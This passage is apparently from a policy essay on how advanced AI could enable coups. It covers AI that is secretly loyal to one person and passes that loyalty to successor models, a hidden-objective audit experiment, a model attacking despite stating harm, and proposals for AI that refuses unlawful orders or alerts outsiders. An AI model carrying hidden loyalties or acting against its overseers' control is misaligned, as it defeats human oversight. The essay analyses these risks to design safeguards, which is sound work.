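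The need for labor also limits how closely a state can watch its people, even when all its officials are willing to help. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of about 16 million people. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million. An AI system that could read messages and watch cameras would remove the need for most of those employees.

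Suppose an unlawful operation needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 go along is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. If 50 copies of one AI model do the work instead, they will probably all make the same choice, so with the same 5% chance of refusal, the operation has about a 95% chance of going ahead. These numbers are invented, and real people influence each other, which makes the human check weaker than this calculation implies. But replacing people with copies would still make it much weaker.

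Criminal law would also become a weaker check. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts, so the threat of prison restrains a president largely through subordinates who fear it. AI systems doing those subordinates' work would have no reason to fear prison.

### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over an established democracy. One risk factor is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. In one of their scenarios, the military replaces soldiers with robots and trains them to follow both the law and the president, without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict.

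Another risk is secret loyalty. Someone who controls training could build a system that passes its tests and does its job but covertly serves one person. If that system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

The last risk factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the best systems for hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have about $10^{23}$ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$, so the company could run 1 million to 10 billion copies of an AI as efficient as the brain. Even at the low end, a million copies working around the clock would work as many hours as almost 5 million people, more than twice the federal civilian workforce.

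A single national project would make secret loyalties in its AI models harder to find. If no other lab had comparable models, no outsider would have the skill to audit the project's systems, and the AI tools it used to audit itself might have the same secret loyalty. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best models. The military and the civil service would depend on one supplier, so one corrupted model could reach both.

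The project's director could be a danger as well as the president. In one of Davidson and colleagues' fictional scenarios, the director of a national project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build secret loyalty into military systems, and when the president escalates a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House. A president therefore has selfish reasons to want strong checks on the project.

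Davidson and colleagues' argument rests mostly on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios. They don't estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup, and some of their scenarios need robots that can fully replace soldiers. More than 200 coups have succeeded since 1950, but very few in mature democracies. But a small force can succeed if everyone else stands aside, as in 1967, when 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Exclusive access seems the most pressing risk, because it doesn't depend on robots and a secret national project would create it almost by design.

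### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want rules that forbid partisan use of government AI and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. Auditors with access to the training data and code would look for secret loyalties. In an experiment Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective. The teams that could see its training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. The project would also need security against its own leaders, such as having several people review all the code used in training.

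They would also buy military AI from several suppliers. This protects the country only if the other suppliers' systems would resist a plotter who had corrupted one of them. If a small force can win while everyone else stands aside, having three suppliers gives a plotter three chances to corrupt one. A project that merged the labs would make buying from several suppliers impossible from the start.

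Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. But they argue that many people who seize power are opportunists, who might never try unless they came across an easy chance. That is a good reason to put safeguards in place early, though they would do less against a president who took office already planning to seize power.

### A chain of command for AI

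Harris and Harris worry that one person at a console could launch a cyberattack that cripples a country, without anyone else approving it or knowing about it. They want a chain of command in place before the project needs it, and they asked nuclear specialists how to design one. They state their goals firmly but leave most of the mechanisms as open questions.

| Part of the chain | What Harris and Harris want | What they leave open |
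|---|---|---|
| Sign-offs | Independent approval of major decisions | How many people, and which decisions are major |
| Instructions to the most dangerous models | Some way of validating them | How to do it |
| Urgent decisions | Narrow powers for a few operators or officials | Which decisions qualify |
| Contact with researchers | Overseers talk to them directly and constantly | Little |
| Whistleblowers | Explicit protection, and a duty to report problems | The legal details |
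| Very persuasive models | Nobody questions one alone | How persuasive is too persuasive |
| People in the chain | Tests for duress and foreign influence | Who runs the tests, and how |
| Elected officials | The project answers to them | How |

Requiring more sign-offs reduces the risk of abuse but increases the risk of delay. Suppose there are five officials, each with a 10% chance of approving an unlawful order and a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour. If any three can approve an order, an unlawful one gets through about 0.9% of the time, and enough officials are reachable 99% of the time. If all five must approve, an unlawful order almost never gets through, but all five are reachable only 59% of the time. Three of five looks much better, but the calculation assumes that the officials decide independently. They won't if the president appointed all five and can fire them, or if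 they all rely on the same AI for advice.

Defining major decisions by their consequences would make sense. They could include any attack on outside networks, use against people in the United States, change to what the system refuses, or transfer of the weights. Officials might split a large operation into small steps to stay under the threshold, so overseers would need to see related orders together.

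Instructions to an AI agent are harder to validate than a launch order. Officials could sign a request, but the agent may turn it into thousands of steps and write instructions for other agents. Restricting which networks, weapons and data the agent can reach would probably provide more protection than checking the request's wording.

For urgent cases, Harris and Harris point to the nuclear commanders who can act without the president in some situations. A project could let cyber operators block an attack on an American network but require approval before they strike back. Each delegation of authority should expire after a fixed time, because the military's custody of the bomb grew through exceptions that nobody reversed.

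Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detail on how staff could object. She proposes a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them. A representative would argue the case so that the employee could stay anonymous. She also suggests protecting employees who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The current standard for contractors' staff refers to a "substantial and specific danger", which a researcher with an ambiguous test result could rarely prove.

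Her reports on dangerous capabilities would go to the project's leaders and its internal audit and risk teams. This would work for technical dangers but not when the leaders are the problem, so employees would also need a protected route to Congress. Watchdogs inside the executive branch are easy to remove. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

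### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Davidson and colleagues propose training AI systems to follow the law, so that they would refuse some of the orders that humans would have refused. If this worked, it could be a stronger check than human refusal, because all 50 copies in the earlier example would refuse together and none would fear losing a job.

Today's military systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for obeying the law. Commanders may be reluctant to accept a system that can refuse orders, because a wrong refusal during a battle could get people killed.

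An AI system that tried to follow the law could still be fooled. If its developers trained it on the letter of the law, it might accept a loophole that no soldier would take seriously, and a leader with exclusive access to a powerful model could use it to search for one. Officials could also lie to the system, which may have no way to check a claim that Congress approved an operation an hour ago. And some steps toward a coup might be legal, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI, so developers would have to forbid them separately.

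A model can also break a rule it has learned. In tests, Mythos 5 often attacked even when its output stated that attacking would do harm. Whoever holds the weights can also try to train the model to stop refusing. The project could give several outside bodies a digital fingerprint of the approved model so that they could detect changes, but they would need a way to check which model was running.

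Davidson and colleagues also suggest that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This seems a better place to start than having the systems refuse such requests, because a mistaken refusal could lose a battle and a false alarm would just waste an investigator's time. The alerts would have to go to someone the president can't easily fire.

### Who decides what is lawful?

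These safeguards depend on someone deciding what the law allows, and Davidson and colleagues don't have a settled answer for cases where the parties disagree. In a secret emergency, the government's own lawyers would normally decide. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard prisoners, and the department withdrew its main opinion only in 2004, after it leaked. An AI that deferred to government lawyers would have offered no protection against this.

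Letting the AI or the company that built it decide would give either one authority over the law. A judge is a better choice if one can act in time. Since 1978 a special court has ruled in secret on surveillance for foreign intelligence. In an emergency the attorney general can begin surveillance before applying to the court, but must apply within seven days.

A superintelligence project could use a similar court with shorter deadlines. Officials could take defensive and reversible actions immediately and justify them to the court the next day. They would need a duty judge's approval before taking any action that is irreversible or aimed at people in the United States. Waiting for approval would make some lawful operations come too late, but the actions that require it are also those in which a mistake or an abuse would do the most harm.

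The surveillance court has a serious weakness because it usually hears only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. A court for AI would need to receive logs directly from the system and have a lawyer with a security clearance argue against the government.

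### What Congress and the courts could do

Congress would have to create such a court, and would also need to know what the project was doing. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy kept itself informed with a small expert staff, but no small staff could read the work of a million AI agents. Davidson and colleagues propose giving legislators from all major parties information about the project and access to capable AI of their own. The AI would help a great deal with the volume of work to review, but if the same project built it, it could share the flaws of the project's other AI systems.

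They also suggest that the legislature might approve the removal of top officials and even particular high-stakes decisions. In the United States, the Supreme Court has ruled that Congress can't reserve a role in removing executive officials except through impeachment, and can't overrule an executive decision without passing a law. But Congress could pass a law forbidding a step until a later law permits it. If the president and Congress then disagreed, the ban would stay in place. This is far too slow for military operations but would suit a decision to start training a much stronger model.

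Courts have been cautious about interfering with military AI. In April the D.C. Circuit described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". That description leaves out the people whom the surveillance limit might have protected. Civil liberties groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but people the government might monitor would struggle to sue for themselves. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance program by lawyers and journalists because they couldn't show that it would affect them. Congress could require the project to log every domestic use and notify the people affected once secrecy was no longer necessary, as it already does for many criminal wiretaps.

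Courts also rely on the executive branch to enforce their rulings, since the U.S. Marshals belong to the Justice Department. Davidson and colleagues mention possible judicial vetoes over orders to military AI. The project could build such a veto into the system by requiring a judge's cryptographic key to run certain tasks. This would stop an official acting alone, but probably not a president whose staff held the model weights and could run a copy without that requirement.

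### Should the developer have a veto?

If Congress and the courts can't see or stop a misuse in time, the company that built the system may be the only outsider able to refuse. Hegseth rejected giving companies that power when he told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. According to Judge Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), President Trump wrote that the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints decide how the military fights. Thayer likewise argues that those "most accountable to the American people" should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations".

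The D.C. Circuit majority supported the Pentagon on narrower grounds and treated balancing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's responsibility. Judge Katsas took seriously "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", quoted in The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. At the May hearing, a government lawyer said Anthropic was effectively demanding "an operational veto" and might have built in restrictions that officials didn't know about. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Anthropic's lawyer denied wanting to second-guess operations.

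The democratic argument is convincing about the conduct of a war. A lab's chief executive who could call off a lawful operation at will would have a power that voters never granted. But the argument supports the authority of Congress at least as much as the Pentagon's. Hegseth is an appointee, and he issued his any-lawful-use rule in a memorandum, without a vote. Voters also can't punish misuse that stays secret, and elections offer no remedy once a coup has ended them.

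On the other side, Amodei argues that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. For example, in 2018 the Supreme Court generally required a warrant before the government could obtain a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies have also bought similar data from brokers. This gap mattered less when few people could analyze millions of records. An any-lawful-use clause would let the government use AI to exploit the gap until Congress or a court closed it, so a company's refusal could give them time to act.

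Davidson and colleagues support a limited version of this check. They suggest contracts that let both the government and the lab veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments, partly because the government can't rewrite a contract alone. In Anthropic's court case, the D.C. Circuit lists outside briefs supporting the company from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only Thayer's brief supported the government. However, someone could think the Pentagon punished Anthropic unfairly without wanting any lab to have a veto.

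A lab's veto matters more when there are fewer labs. Anthropic's refusal did little to limit the military's options, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. If a national project merged the labs, a veto would be a much stronger check on the government, but it would also be much more dangerous.

The most serious objection is that the lab's leaders could seize power themselves. Davidson and colleagues consider executives the most likely source of secret loyalties. A company's board may not stop them. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the function of OpenAI's board was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed.

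But the power to refuse a use is different from the power to command the system. A contract that lets a chief executive reject mass surveillance doesn't help that executive carry it out. The danger of a corporate coup comes from control over training and the weights, which a lab can have without a veto. Removing the veto would leave that danger in place, and the government would still need to audit the lab's models.

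A narrow veto for labs therefore seems worth having if Congress writes it into law. It could cover a short public list of uses, such as mass surveillance of Americans or helping a president stay in office illegally. A lab that refused an order would have to tell the duty judge and congressional leaders immediately, and the judge would decide whether the order went ahead. The law could also ban undisclosed restrictions, which the Pentagon has fairly complained about.

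Individual employees should have some protection, because a company's leaders may side with the government. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's work analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees have this influence only while the project needs them. Davidson and colleagues want them to keep a say in development even after AI could replace them. Claude already writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, so a rule requiring human approval of important changes would have to come soon.
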